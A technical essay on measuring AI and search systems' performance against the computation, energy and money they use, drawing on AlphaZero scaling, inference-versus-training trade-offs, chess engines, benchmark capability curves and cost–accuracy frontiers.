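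Between random and perfect play, ten times more training computation added about 500 Elo points on every board size. An agent with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of the time. Jones noticed that a simple game of chance gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has computation, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the draws wins exactly 2/3 of the time. This is brute-force search in which each player keeps its best pick. The match is approximate, because the game of chance would give 400 Elo points for a tenfold increase instead of 500, and Jones treated it as a coincidence pending evidence from other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

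Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times more training made up for about 15 times less computation during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. According to Jones, the two substitute so easily because a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

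This exchange rate determines how a developer should divide a budget. Let T be the training cost, R the running cost per move and n the number of moves the agent will ever make. At a fixed strength, a 1% increase in T allows a cut of about 1.18% in R, because log 15 / log 10 is 1.18. The total cost, T + nR, is lowest when another unit of training saves exactly one unit of running, which happens when

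T = 1.18 × nR

So the developer should spend about 54% of the total on training and 46% on running, whatever n is. If the developer does this, the amortized cost is about 2.2 times the running cost, so charging for training lowers the surplus by only about 1.1 bits. The measurer doesn't need to know the number of uses. But this shortcut works only if the developer forecast that number correctly, and it fails when the search is already as small as it can be.

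### The exchange rate for language models

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed ways to trade training computation against running computation in other AI systems for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten in one kind of computation by using more of the other. For example, a developer can train a smaller model on more data than would minimize training computation, and get a model that performs just as well and takes less computation to run. In the other direction, they estimated that for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, such as writing code that has to pass automatic tests, a million times more running computation could replace a thousand times more training.

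Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used published results for recent language models to look for the trade-off between computation used in training and in running a model (inference). The study was part of a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed legal limits on training computation. Developers might evade such limits by using more inference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Models trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that each tenfold reduction in training computation requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). The token counts above give a factor of 14, close to Jones's 15.

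Counting tokens overstates the saving in operations, however. A model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training computation, so a model trained with ten times the computation is about three times as large and uses about three times the computation per token. The saving in operations is therefore nearer 4.5 times. The two groups also contain different models from different developers, so better data or methods could account for part of the gap.

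The exchange rate also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much computation to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. A single exchange rate for language models would therefore be wrong for many tasks. Beyond some budget, extra tokens stop helping at all, and only more training can improve the score.

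### How fast running costs fall

The running cost of a given result is also falling each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price on the market. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the rate depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

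Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their profits. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room for a markup, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about a factor of three per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes the figure from their work as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Ruiloba Portilla finds a much faster median fall of 73 times a year in the price of reaching a fixed score on a broad index of tests, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. A weighted average of the same trends also dropped from 32,000 to 27 when a single threshold was removed.

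A factor of 3.22 adds 1.7 surplus bits a year if the measurer counts only the resources used to run a model. Some of that gain could be illusory, because developers who train small models for longer shift resources from running to training. But training has also come to need less computation. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models by their training computation and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Methods shared across the field cut the training computation for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Among major developers, the least training computation that reached a score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell by a factor of 50.

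These figures probably overstate the saving. Small models often learn from the answers of larger ones, but the resources counted for training the small model don't include those used to train the larger one. An amortized total should include a share of the larger model's training.

Falling costs also limit the number of uses, because customers leave a model once a cheaper one matches it. Suppose the trained searcher solves a million problems a second and a better one replaces it after two years. It will have solved about 6.3 × 10^13 problems, so its surplus is 25.8 bits, about four less than the 30 it would approach if people used it forever.

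### A brain and a data centre

Comparisons of people with machines often count the resources used in training for only one side. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained about this in February 2026. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses "to do one inference query", meaning to answer a single question. He said that a person takes 20 years of life and food to become smart, and that this follows the evolution of 100 billion earlier people. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it fairer to compare the energy used per answer after training, and guessed that AI had probably caught up with people on that measure.

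A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took 310 million kilowatt-hours. The estimate is based on 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, plus the energy used by other equipment and cooling. It is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred the chip hours largely from vague public statements by xAI.

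| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3,500 kWh (brain, 20 years) | 310,000,000 kWh (Grok 4) |
| One answer | 0.33 Wh (one minute of thought) | 0.34 Wh (average ChatGPT query) |

Training Grok 4 therefore used as much energy as 88,000 brains use in 20 years. Counting the whole body, at 100 watts, reduces that to about 18,000 people. The figure for a ChatGPT query is Altman's own, from June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. Long answers use more energy. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (July 2026), a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. For a 1,000-watt oven, that looser limit is 2.8 watt-hours, or what a brain uses in about eight minutes.

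Altman's guess is plausible if a query replaces at least a few minutes of thought. If the comparison includes training, the result depends on the number of uses. Suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years and gives one answer a minute. That makes 4.8 million answers, so learning adds 0.73 watt-hours to each, for a total of 1.06. A model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4 and uses as much per query as ChatGPT would use less energy per answer than the person after about 430 billion answers, about the output of 89,000 such careers. If each answer would take a person ten minutes instead of one, and learning adds ten times as much energy to each, the model breaks even after about 30 billion. These comparisons assume equally good answers, which is a large assumption for questions that take a person ten minutes.

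### Evolution and schooling

If each of the 100 billion ancestors Altman mentions lived 30 years with a 20-watt brain, counting them would add about 5 × 10^14 kilowatt-hours to the human total, or 1.7 million times the estimate for Grok 4.

But language models learn from what people wrote, so the resources used by the same ancestors belong in the machine's total. Adding them in full to both sides hides the other differences. Training the model uses 16.4 doublings more than raising the person if the ancestors are left out, but less than a millionth of a doubling more if they are included. Resources that both systems share are better left out, because they don't show which system is more efficient.

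An algorithm such as AlphaZero is a harder case because it learns only from its own games, although its designers evolved. Even so, the 100 billion ancestors produced legs and immune systems as well as brains, and their descendants use those brains for everything they do. No accounting rule determines how much of the ancestors' resources should count toward a person's skill at Hex.

Yudkowsky's comparison of evolution with human engineers counts evolution's resources separately. Each process's total includes the resources it spent on learning, and a person's total excludes the resources evolution used to produce the human brain.

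Chollet reaches a similar result for most of what people inherit. He says evolution can write very little information into the genes, and only about things that stay true for long periods and affect survival. People are therefore born with little knowledge, and they share most of it with other primates. It covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He would build tests that assume only this knowledge, so that every test-taker starts with the same priors.

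Chollet doesn't count inherited ways of learning, such as the expectation that events have causes, as a resource spent, because he sees them as the intelligence that the test should measure. This works when they can be separated from inherited knowledge, but he admits that the line is subjective. It would be even harder to draw for a language model, since the same training gives the model both facts and ways of learning new tasks.

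Schooling belongs in the human total because, unlike evolution, it differs between people and someone has to provide it again for each generation. How much it adds depends on the unit. It adds little energy, since a pupil who spends 1,000 hours a year for 13 years in classes of 25 uses 520 hours of teachers' time, which at 20 watts is about 10 kilowatt-hours. Measured in money or working hours, schooling is one of the largest inputs to raising a person.

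Teachers, in turn, depend on what earlier people discovered. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said he could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a litter or a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he wrote of optimization "processes" rather than optimizers, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. Another commenter asked whether anyone could tell if a wagon in 1850 took more optimization than a car in 1950, and Yudkowsky's definition gives no way to do so. Two builders can be compared when they have access to the same tools and libraries, because the resources spent on that history are then the same for both.

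### What copying changes

People have to learn everything again in each generation, while a developer can copy a trained model's weights in minutes. Raising each additional person with the same skills takes another 3,500 kilowatt-hours, but another copy of Grok 4 needs no further training. The training energy per copy therefore falls with every copy that does useful work.

On Chollet's measure, a new copy of a system scores zero on any task that the original had mastered, because the copy starts with all the relevant information as priors and no generalization difficulty remains. This score is correct as a measure of how well the copy learns, but it would be a poor guide for an employer deciding whether to use the copy.

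Once a model has been trained, the number of copies that can run depends on the available hardware and the computation each copy needs. Tadepalli's model of AI systems that do AI research treats the copies as a population of workers and a fall in the computation needed to run each one as population growth. If that computation falls by his figure of 3.22 times a year, the same chips could run about 3.2 times as many equally capable copies after one year and about ten times as many after two. The same growth in a human workforce would require 20 years of learning for each new person.

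## Choose between average and marginal returns

A developer who gets ten times as much computing power can run ten times as many copies of a model, or give each copy ten times as much computation per problem. The better choice depends on how much the extra computation would improve each copy's answers. A score that combines total bits with total resources doesn't measure that improvement, because it describes the system at a single budget.

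### Hanson's production function

In 2008, Robin Hanson objected to simply dividing optimization by resources and proposed an alternative that includes marginal returns. Economists describe a firm by its production function, a formula that gives its output for any combination of labour, machines and materials. Hanson suggested describing a mind in the same way, with its output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. The function's partial derivatives give the rate at which output rises when one input grows and the others stay the same. For a chess program, these would be the rating points gained from one more second per move or one more gigabyte of memory.

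Hanson counted qualities of the mind, such as IQ in humans, among the features. Researchers have long studied how people's output on different tasks varies with IQ, but he thought even this was hard and did not see how to extend it to arbitrary systems. That would require sorting many kinds of task and input into a few groups, then deciding which inputs and features count as intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that a partial derivative also divides output by input, and asked whether this was so much less naive than dividing the totals. He also wanted to recognize intelligence by watching a whole system from outside, without assuming beforehand what it wants or how it divides up its work. A production function requires both assumptions. A creative system may reach its goal by skipping the usual intermediate steps, in which case a diagram of inputs and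 outputs drawn in advance no longer fits. Market data can't solve this problem because they show only what differences in IQ are worth among humans, and Yudkowsky asked, "how much would you pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund?"

He is right that a derivative is still a ratio, and for brute force it is a worse one than the average. But his objection applies to only one use of the production function. The function gives the output at every budget, so you can calculate the average from it, but you can't recover the function from an average.

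The worry about outside observation is serious for an economy or for natural selection, because nobody can rerun either with twice the inputs. It matters much less for a task with a stated goal and a metered budget, where the tester knows what counts as output and can rerun the same program with a different budget. Measuring bits of optimization also requires a preference ordering, so they are no easier to observe from outside than Hanson's output.

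### Four measures on one curve

Let B(N) be the average bits that a system gets from N trials. The average return is B(N) / N. The marginal return is what the next trial adds, B(N + 1) − B(N). Bits per doubling are B(2N) − B(N). Economists widely use elasticity, the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in input, which equals the marginal return divided by the average return.

For brute force, B(N) is H_N / ln 2, the formula that set the baseline:

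| Trials N | Average return | Marginal return | Bits per doubling | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.044 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.000020 | 0.0000014 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Only the bits gained per doubling settle at a constant. The marginal return falls by a factor of about 520,000 from the top row to the bottom, seven times the factor for the average return, so the raw derivative favours small budgets even more than dividing optimization by resources does. After N picks, the next pick beats all of them with probability 1/(N + 1), and when it does, it adds 1.44 bits on average. The expected gain from one more pick is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of picks already made.

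Bits per doubling are constant for brute force because its cost grows exponentially with the bits. Other kinds of cost make other measures constant:

| Steps needed for B bits | Example | Constant measure |
|---|---|---|
| c × B | Opening many small locks one by one | Average and marginal return, both 1/c |
| B^k | Schoolbook multiplication of longer and longer numbers, with k = 2 | Elasticity, 1/k |
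| 2^(aB) | Blind search, with a = 1 | Bits per doubling, 1/a |

In the last row, doubling the steps adds 1 to the exponent aB, so B rises by 1/a. Grover's algorithm has a = 1/2, so it gains two bits per doubling. Suppose a satisfiability program takes 1.31^n steps on formulas with n variables and one satisfying assignment. Solving such a formula counts as n bits. Since 1.31 is about 2^0.39, a is 0.39 and the program gains about 2.6 bits per doubling. Making the program a thousand times faster would raise its bits at every budget but would not change its gain per doubling.

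### A slope needs a level

On the ten-stop delivery route, dynamic programming already achieves the maximum 21.8 bits, so doubling its computation adds nothing. A driver who picks routes at random gains 0.72 bits by going from one pick to two. Ranking by bits gained per doubling of resources therefore puts the driver first, as dividing bits by resources did.

The same program has a steep slope when the task grows. Going from 10 stops to 11 multiplies the additions by 2.4 and adds 3.5 bits, or 2.7 bits per doubling of the additions. Going from 20 stops to 21 adds 3.8 bits per doubling. Whoever measures the slope therefore has to say whether the budget grew on a fixed task or the task grew with the budget.

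Slopes are also easy to manipulate. A program that gets 20 bits from 2^10 trials and 30 from 2^20 gains one bit per doubling of trials. If its developer makes it return a worthless answer at the smaller budget, it goes from 0 bits to 30 and gains three bits per doubling, although it has become worse.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed scalability as a dimension of intelligence, and suspected that a mind that can use extra resources is superior to one that does better at a particular budget but can't scale. Scalability is reasonable as one dimension of several, but used alone it would rank brute force very high, since brute force gains one bit per doubling of resources until it exhausts the search space.

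Reporting the level and the slope together avoids these errors. The level is the number of bits at an agreed reference budget N₀, and the slope s is the gain per doubling around that budget:

B(N) ≈ B(N₀) + s × log₂(N / N₀)

If we count output as 1/p, the average number of random picks needed to match the result, the same line becomes 1/p = A × N^s. Economists often use production functions of this form, where A is a firm's productivity and s is its output elasticity. When s is 1, the surplus in bits is log₂ A at every budget. Otherwise, the surplus changes by s − 1 bits each time the budget doubles.

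Of the two earlier programs whose order depended on the budget, the first has a level of 30 bits at 2^10 trials and a slope of 0.2, and the second has a level of 20 bits and a slope of 2. The 10-bit gap closes by 1.8 bits per doubling, so the second program catches up after 5.6 doublings, at about 48,000 trials. If the first program kept its slope of 0.2, even brute force would catch up with it after about 24 doublings.

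The slope also determines how many more resources a system needs to close a gap in bits. A system that is D bits behind and gains s bits per doubling of resources needs D/s doublings to catch up, or 2^(D/s) times its present resources. A 10-bit gap therefore takes 32 times the resources at a slope of 2, and 2^50 times, or about a quadrillion, at a slope of 0.2.

### Comparing growth rates instead of values

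*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) instead discards levels altogether. It builds on a game that Hibbard used to measure intelligence in 2011. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor tries to match the evader, and it learns the evader if it matches every time from some round on.

Evaders that do more computation are harder to predict. Let t(n) be the most steps that an evader takes to choose after n rounds. Hibbard's original measure compared t with a fixed list of functions and scored a predictor by how far down the list it could go while still learning every evader. Alexander and Hibbard argue that the list was somewhat arbitrary and that the underlying idea is to compare growth rates. In one version, a predictor has level O(n²) if it learns every evader whose t(n) grows no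 faster than n². A predictor that also learns every evader whose t(n) grows like n³ reaches a higher level.

No scale of real numbers can rank all growth rates. Suppose one did, giving faster-growing functions larger scores without any upper limit. Then we could pick functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … so that each fₙ has a score above n. The function g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) + 1 eventually outgrows every function in the sequence, so its score would have to exceed every whole number, which is impossible for a real number. Bits per doubling has the same limitation when the number of steps doesn't grow exponentially with the bits gained. If one program needs B² steps to gain B bits and another needs B³, both gain more and more bits per doubling as the number of steps grows, so the limiting slope is infinite for both and doesn't separate them.

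Alexander and Hibbard therefore try more exotic number systems, such as the ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. Some of these systems are very fine-grained, but the finest depend on mathematical objects that nobody can construct explicitly. No program can compute Hibbard's measure or its variations, and no program can decide in general which of two predictors scores higher on the original measure.

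A more basic problem for resource accounting is that Alexander and Hibbard's measure ignores the predictor's own running time, so, like raw bits, it favors whoever uses the most resources. To show that high levels are reachable, they describe a predictor with a time limit f(n). In round n, it runs the first n possible programs for up to f(n) steps, rejects those that disagree with the evader's past choices, and copies the first one left. A higher limit gives the same method a higher level. The measure also ignores any finite number of mistakes, so a predictor that guesses wrong a trillion times before it stops making mistakes can still reach the top.

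### Playing strength per doubling in chess

People have long measured slopes for chess programs, because anyone can give a program more time and count how many more games it wins. A gap of 120 Elo points means the stronger player's odds of winning are 2 to 1. In Jones's game of chance, each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws also has 2 to 1 odds. Gaining 120 points per doubling of resources therefore roughly corresponds to the one bit that brute force gains.

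In early experiments, the chess program Belle gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply (one player's move) of search. If each ply took about six times as much work, which is typical of a well-pruned search, that is about 77 points per doubling of work. The forum thread *SMP SF Formula* quotes a similar figure for a version of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, that did not yet use a neural network to evaluate positions. With eight times as much thinking time as its opponent, an otherwise identical copy, it won 561 games out of 1,000, drew 434 and lost 5. That is a gain of 218 points, or 73 per doubling.

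Replacing one processor with eight gained only 179 points, or 60 per doubling. For brute force, doubling the machines is as good as doubling the time, but a chess search uses earlier results to decide what to examine next, so some of the parallel work is wasted. Hanson's separate derivative for each input shows this difference, which a single total of machine-hours would hide.

The slope can fall from about 300 points per doubling at very low budgets to about 30 some ten doublings later. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test in which Stockfish played 100 games against itself, with 90 seconds for 40 moves on one side and 45 seconds on the other. The gap was 14 points. With so few games, the standard error is perhaps 15 to 25 points, so the result is compatible with no gain, though probably not with the usual 70. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*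 reports the same flattening across more than 110,000 games, most of them at low budgets.

Part of the flattening comes from chess itself. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so two strong engines have little room to beat each other. In an experiment by the computer scientist Ernst Heinz, the program Fritz6 played against versions of itself that searched to different depths, from 5 to 12 plies. As the depth grew, the deeper version won less often and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same. Blass estimates in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that today's top engines gain almost nothing from a doubling, and suggests that they might gain more under rules without draws.

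The level of chess programs' performance shows that they have become better at using computation, though someone who measured only the slope would conclude the opposite. Stockfish can beat an opponent as strong as the best human players by examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second, which is at least 2,000 times as many per move.

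### Whether gaps close

The slope also determines whether a developer with a small budget can ever catch up with a rich one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Better hardware and algorithms increase the effective computation of both. Suppose it grows 12-fold a year for the rich developer and 3-fold a year for the poor one.

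If performance rises by s units per doubling of computation, the gap widens by 2s units every year, forever. If performance has a maximum, both developers approach it, and the gap widens for a while but eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues found that the boundary between these cases is the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which gains one unit each time computation is squared, as in going from 2^10 to 2^20 to 2^40. On that measure, the gap in this example settles at about 1.2 units. They proved that, for a measure with no maximum and sufficiently regular growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than this.

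Any constant number of bits per doubling is far above the boundary. But bits on a fixed task have a maximum, so the poor developer catches up on that task. The gap can last on tasks that keep growing. The theorem covers only the long run, not how many years the gap takes to close. A closing gap also doesn't help the trailing developer in a contest where the best system takes the whole prize, since an arbitrarily small lead still wins.

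Benchmark scores run from 0 to 100% and typically follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training computation, so a model's gain per doubling of computation depends on where it is on the curve. With a standard S-curve, the same small percentage increase in computation raises a score of 50% about five times as much as a score of 95%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, remove this effect by estimating one capability number for each of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a benchmark score is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The resulting capability number C rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation F:

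C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the slope, and b is a level that rises as developers find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much training computation to reach the same capability.

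The estimate is only as accurate as the slope. Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of about 4, while Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. The capability scale is arbitrary. Doubling every capability number would leave the fit equally good and double both the level and the slope, so their ratio, and the resource multiplier calculated from it, would stay the same.

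### Larger models and longer answers

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured two slopes, one for the problems a model can solve and one for the tokens it uses to solve them. They tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four simple tasks such as adding a list of numbers. They generated 100 problems for each task at each length, up to 500 items.

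The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with problem length. The scale of this decline, ν, is the length at which the success rate drops to about 37% of its starting value, ignoring the small floor in the fit. On addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size multiplied ν by about 1.6. The number of tokens in correct answers barely changed with model size. On a task of looking up one item in a list, the estimated exponent for token count was −0.03 (interval −0.32 to 0.25).

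A larger model also does more arithmetic for each token. If that work is proportional to the number of parameters, the largest model used about 47 times as much computation per answer as the smallest on problems of the same length. It could handle lists about 14 times as long, so the smallest model could handle 3.4 times the list length per billion parameters.

Laber and colleagues describe these as diminishing returns, but the same results look very different when measured in bits. If the exponential held exactly, the smallest model would add 500 numbers correctly about once in 170 million attempts, and the largest about once in four. The larger model would then save about 25 bits of blind retrying over 5.5 doublings in size, or 4.6 bits per doubling. A test with 100 problems per length can't confirm a success rate as low as one in 170 million, so that rate is an extrapolation. The five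 models also come from two base families, which could account for part of the trend.

The marginal return on extra computation for running a fixed model is less regular. Fogelson and colleagues report that performance usually improves predictably over a wide range of budgets and then levels off. Laber and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy peaks at some length of the chain of reasoning and then declines, so the marginal return can even be negative.

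### The unit of output

Suppose a task takes several independent steps and fails if any step goes wrong. The error rate per step halves from each row of the table to the next.

| Errors per step | Success on a 69-step task | Steps in a task with 50% success | log₂ of those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 69 | 6.1 |
| 0.5% | 71% | 138 | 7.1 |
| 0.25% | 84% | 277 | 8.1 |
| 0.125% | 92% | 554 | 9.1 |

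If each halving of errors takes the same multiple of computation, the same system shows diminishing returns when measured by success rate, increasing returns when measured by task length, and constant returns when measured by the logarithm of task length. Under an idealized model of a benchmark, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's errors takes about 90 times as much training computation.

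One example compares two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer errors within that time, so a better model brings little further benefit once the success rate nears 100%. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task, and this benefit has no maximum. Each engineer's measure suits their purpose. Likewise in chess, an engine's odds against a fixed opponent could keep rising if there were no draws, while its win rate can't pass 100%. Any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer no longer has an advantage for that purpose.

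Ho and colleagues found that their capability number predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. At the average slope from the Llama models, each doubling of training computation would add a constant 0.12 units of capability, which would lengthen the horizon by a constant percentage, about 54%.

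Some people choose the unit so that returns are constant. The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the logarithm of effective computation is the most natural scale for intelligence, because benchmark curves on that scale are symmetrical and about equally wide. Its guess is that a tenfold increase in effective computation is worth about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases. A commenter objected that the curves look alike by design, because benchmark makers choose questions that are moderately hard for current models and don't publish tests that models have already mastered.

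The objection weakens the evidence for the scale, and the scale is also circular. If intelligence is defined as the logarithm of effective computation, every doubling adds the same amount by definition, and no experiment could find diminishing returns. Bits of optimization have a milder form of this problem. Brute force gains one bit per doubling by construction, but the slopes of other systems can still be measured. A slope of 2.6 means that doubling the system's budget gains as many bits as 2.6 doublings of brute force.

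## Report a curve when one number misleads

A level and a slope describe a system well only near the budget where they were measured. Further from that budget, the system may stop improving or improve faster. The two numbers can't show these changes, but a performance–resource curve can, because it plots the system's result against its budget.

Yudkowsky's partial ordering needs such curves too. It ranks minds by their results with the same resources but doesn't fix the size of the shared budget, so applying it means comparing two minds at every budget that matters. Mind X dominates mind Y if X does at least as well at every budget and better at one or more. If each does better at some budgets, their curves cross and neither dominates.

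Suppose that N trials earn system A 20 + 0.5 log₂ N bits of optimization, and system B 5 + log₂ N.

| Trials N | Bits, A | Bits, B | Surplus bits, A | Surplus bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 2^20 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 35 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 2^40 | 40 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 2^50 | 45 | 55 | −5 | 5 |

A starts 15 bits ahead but gains only half a bit per doubling of trials, while B gains a full bit, as brute force does. The curves cross where 0.5 log₂ N = 15, at 2^30 trials and 35 bits each, so which system is more intelligent depends on the trial budget. The ranking by surplus bits also reverses at this budget.

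On a plot of results against resources, each run is a point. One run beats another if it does at least as well on both counts and better on one. The Pareto frontier consists of the runs that no other run beats. For A and B, the frontier follows A's curve up to 2^30 trials and B's curve after that.

A third system, C, gets 12 + 0.7 log₂ N bits. It beats B below about 2^23 trials and A above 2^40, so neither dominates it, but at every budget one of them is ahead of it. Someone who can choose a system after learning the budget therefore never needs C, but someone who has to choose beforehand might. Over budgets from 2^10 to 2^50, C is never more than 8 bits behind the best system, while A and B can each be 10 bits behind.

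### Extra result or fewer resources

At 2^20 trials, A reaches 30 bits and B reaches 25, so the vertical distance between their curves is 5 bits. The horizontal distance shows how many times more trials B needs than A to reach the same result, and it depends on which result is the target. B needs 32 times as many trials to reach 30 bits (2^25 against 2^20), but 1,024 times as many to reach 25 bits (2^20 against 2^10). The ratios differ because B's curve is steeper.

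*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used both readings to compare AI models with human researchers on eight open-ended machine-learning problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, and the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the reference. Each model made six attempts per problem.

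The multiplier compares two runs by finding when the stronger one first reached the weaker one's final score. If an expert's 40-hour run ends at a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 2. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Its final scores were only 1.14 times the experts' (1.01 to 1.31), on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0. When the curves are nearly flat, a small lead in score can correspond to many hours.

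The two readings also give different rates of progress. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. First place also depends on the reading. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 that has to keep thinking while its experiments run had the higher final score (1.29) but the lower multiplier (2.11), though these differences are well within the uncertainty.

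The multiplier includes only chip time. When the models' own computation and the experts' pay are also counted, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a human attempt $9,123. The choice of reference, however, favors the experts. With 24 experts on eight problems, the reference is the best of about three attempts, and the best of three random picks averages 1.2 bits more optimization than a single pick.

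When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off at budgets from 5 to 40 hours, the ranking hardly changed, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at budgets of 10 hours or more. They found no clear evidence that a longer budget would have put the experts ahead.

### How to measure a curve

The measurer first has to choose the budgets, ideally in doublings and over the whole range that users would be willing to spend. Results at a single budget can be unrepresentative. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write data for training other models, gave Kimi K3, a language model, 45 minutes per task and then 180. The average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Of the three groups of tasks, the agent did best on AutomationBench with 45 minutes (0.31, against 0.18 on Terminal-Bench-Science) but best on Terminal-Bench-Science with 180 (0.62, against 0.56 on AutomationBench).

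Each budget needs its own runs, and the system should know its budget in advance, since a good plan for a day's work differs from a good plan for a week's. Cutting a long run short, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, measures something slightly different. On the long engineering tasks of *OWE-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 worked longer when its instructions stated a longer limit, while GLM-5.3 worked equally long under eight-hour and sixteen-hour limits. Several short runs don't reproduce a long one either. In a test with two models, the better of two half-length runs scored 0.033 below one full-length run, even with the better one chosen in hindsight.

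The plot should have a logarithmic axis for resources, so that a constant gain per doubling appears as a straight line, and it should show the uncertainty in each point. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) does much of this. It plots the accuracy of AI agents against their cost in dollars on various benchmarks, draws a dashed line through the agents on the Pareto frontier, and adds bars showing the lowest and highest results among repeated runs.

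Even so, much of such a frontier can be noise. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, rebuilt the frontiers for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Of 262 runs, 42 were on a frontier, giving 35 steps from one run to the next more expensive one. In 27 of these steps, the data could not show that the more expensive run was really more accurate.

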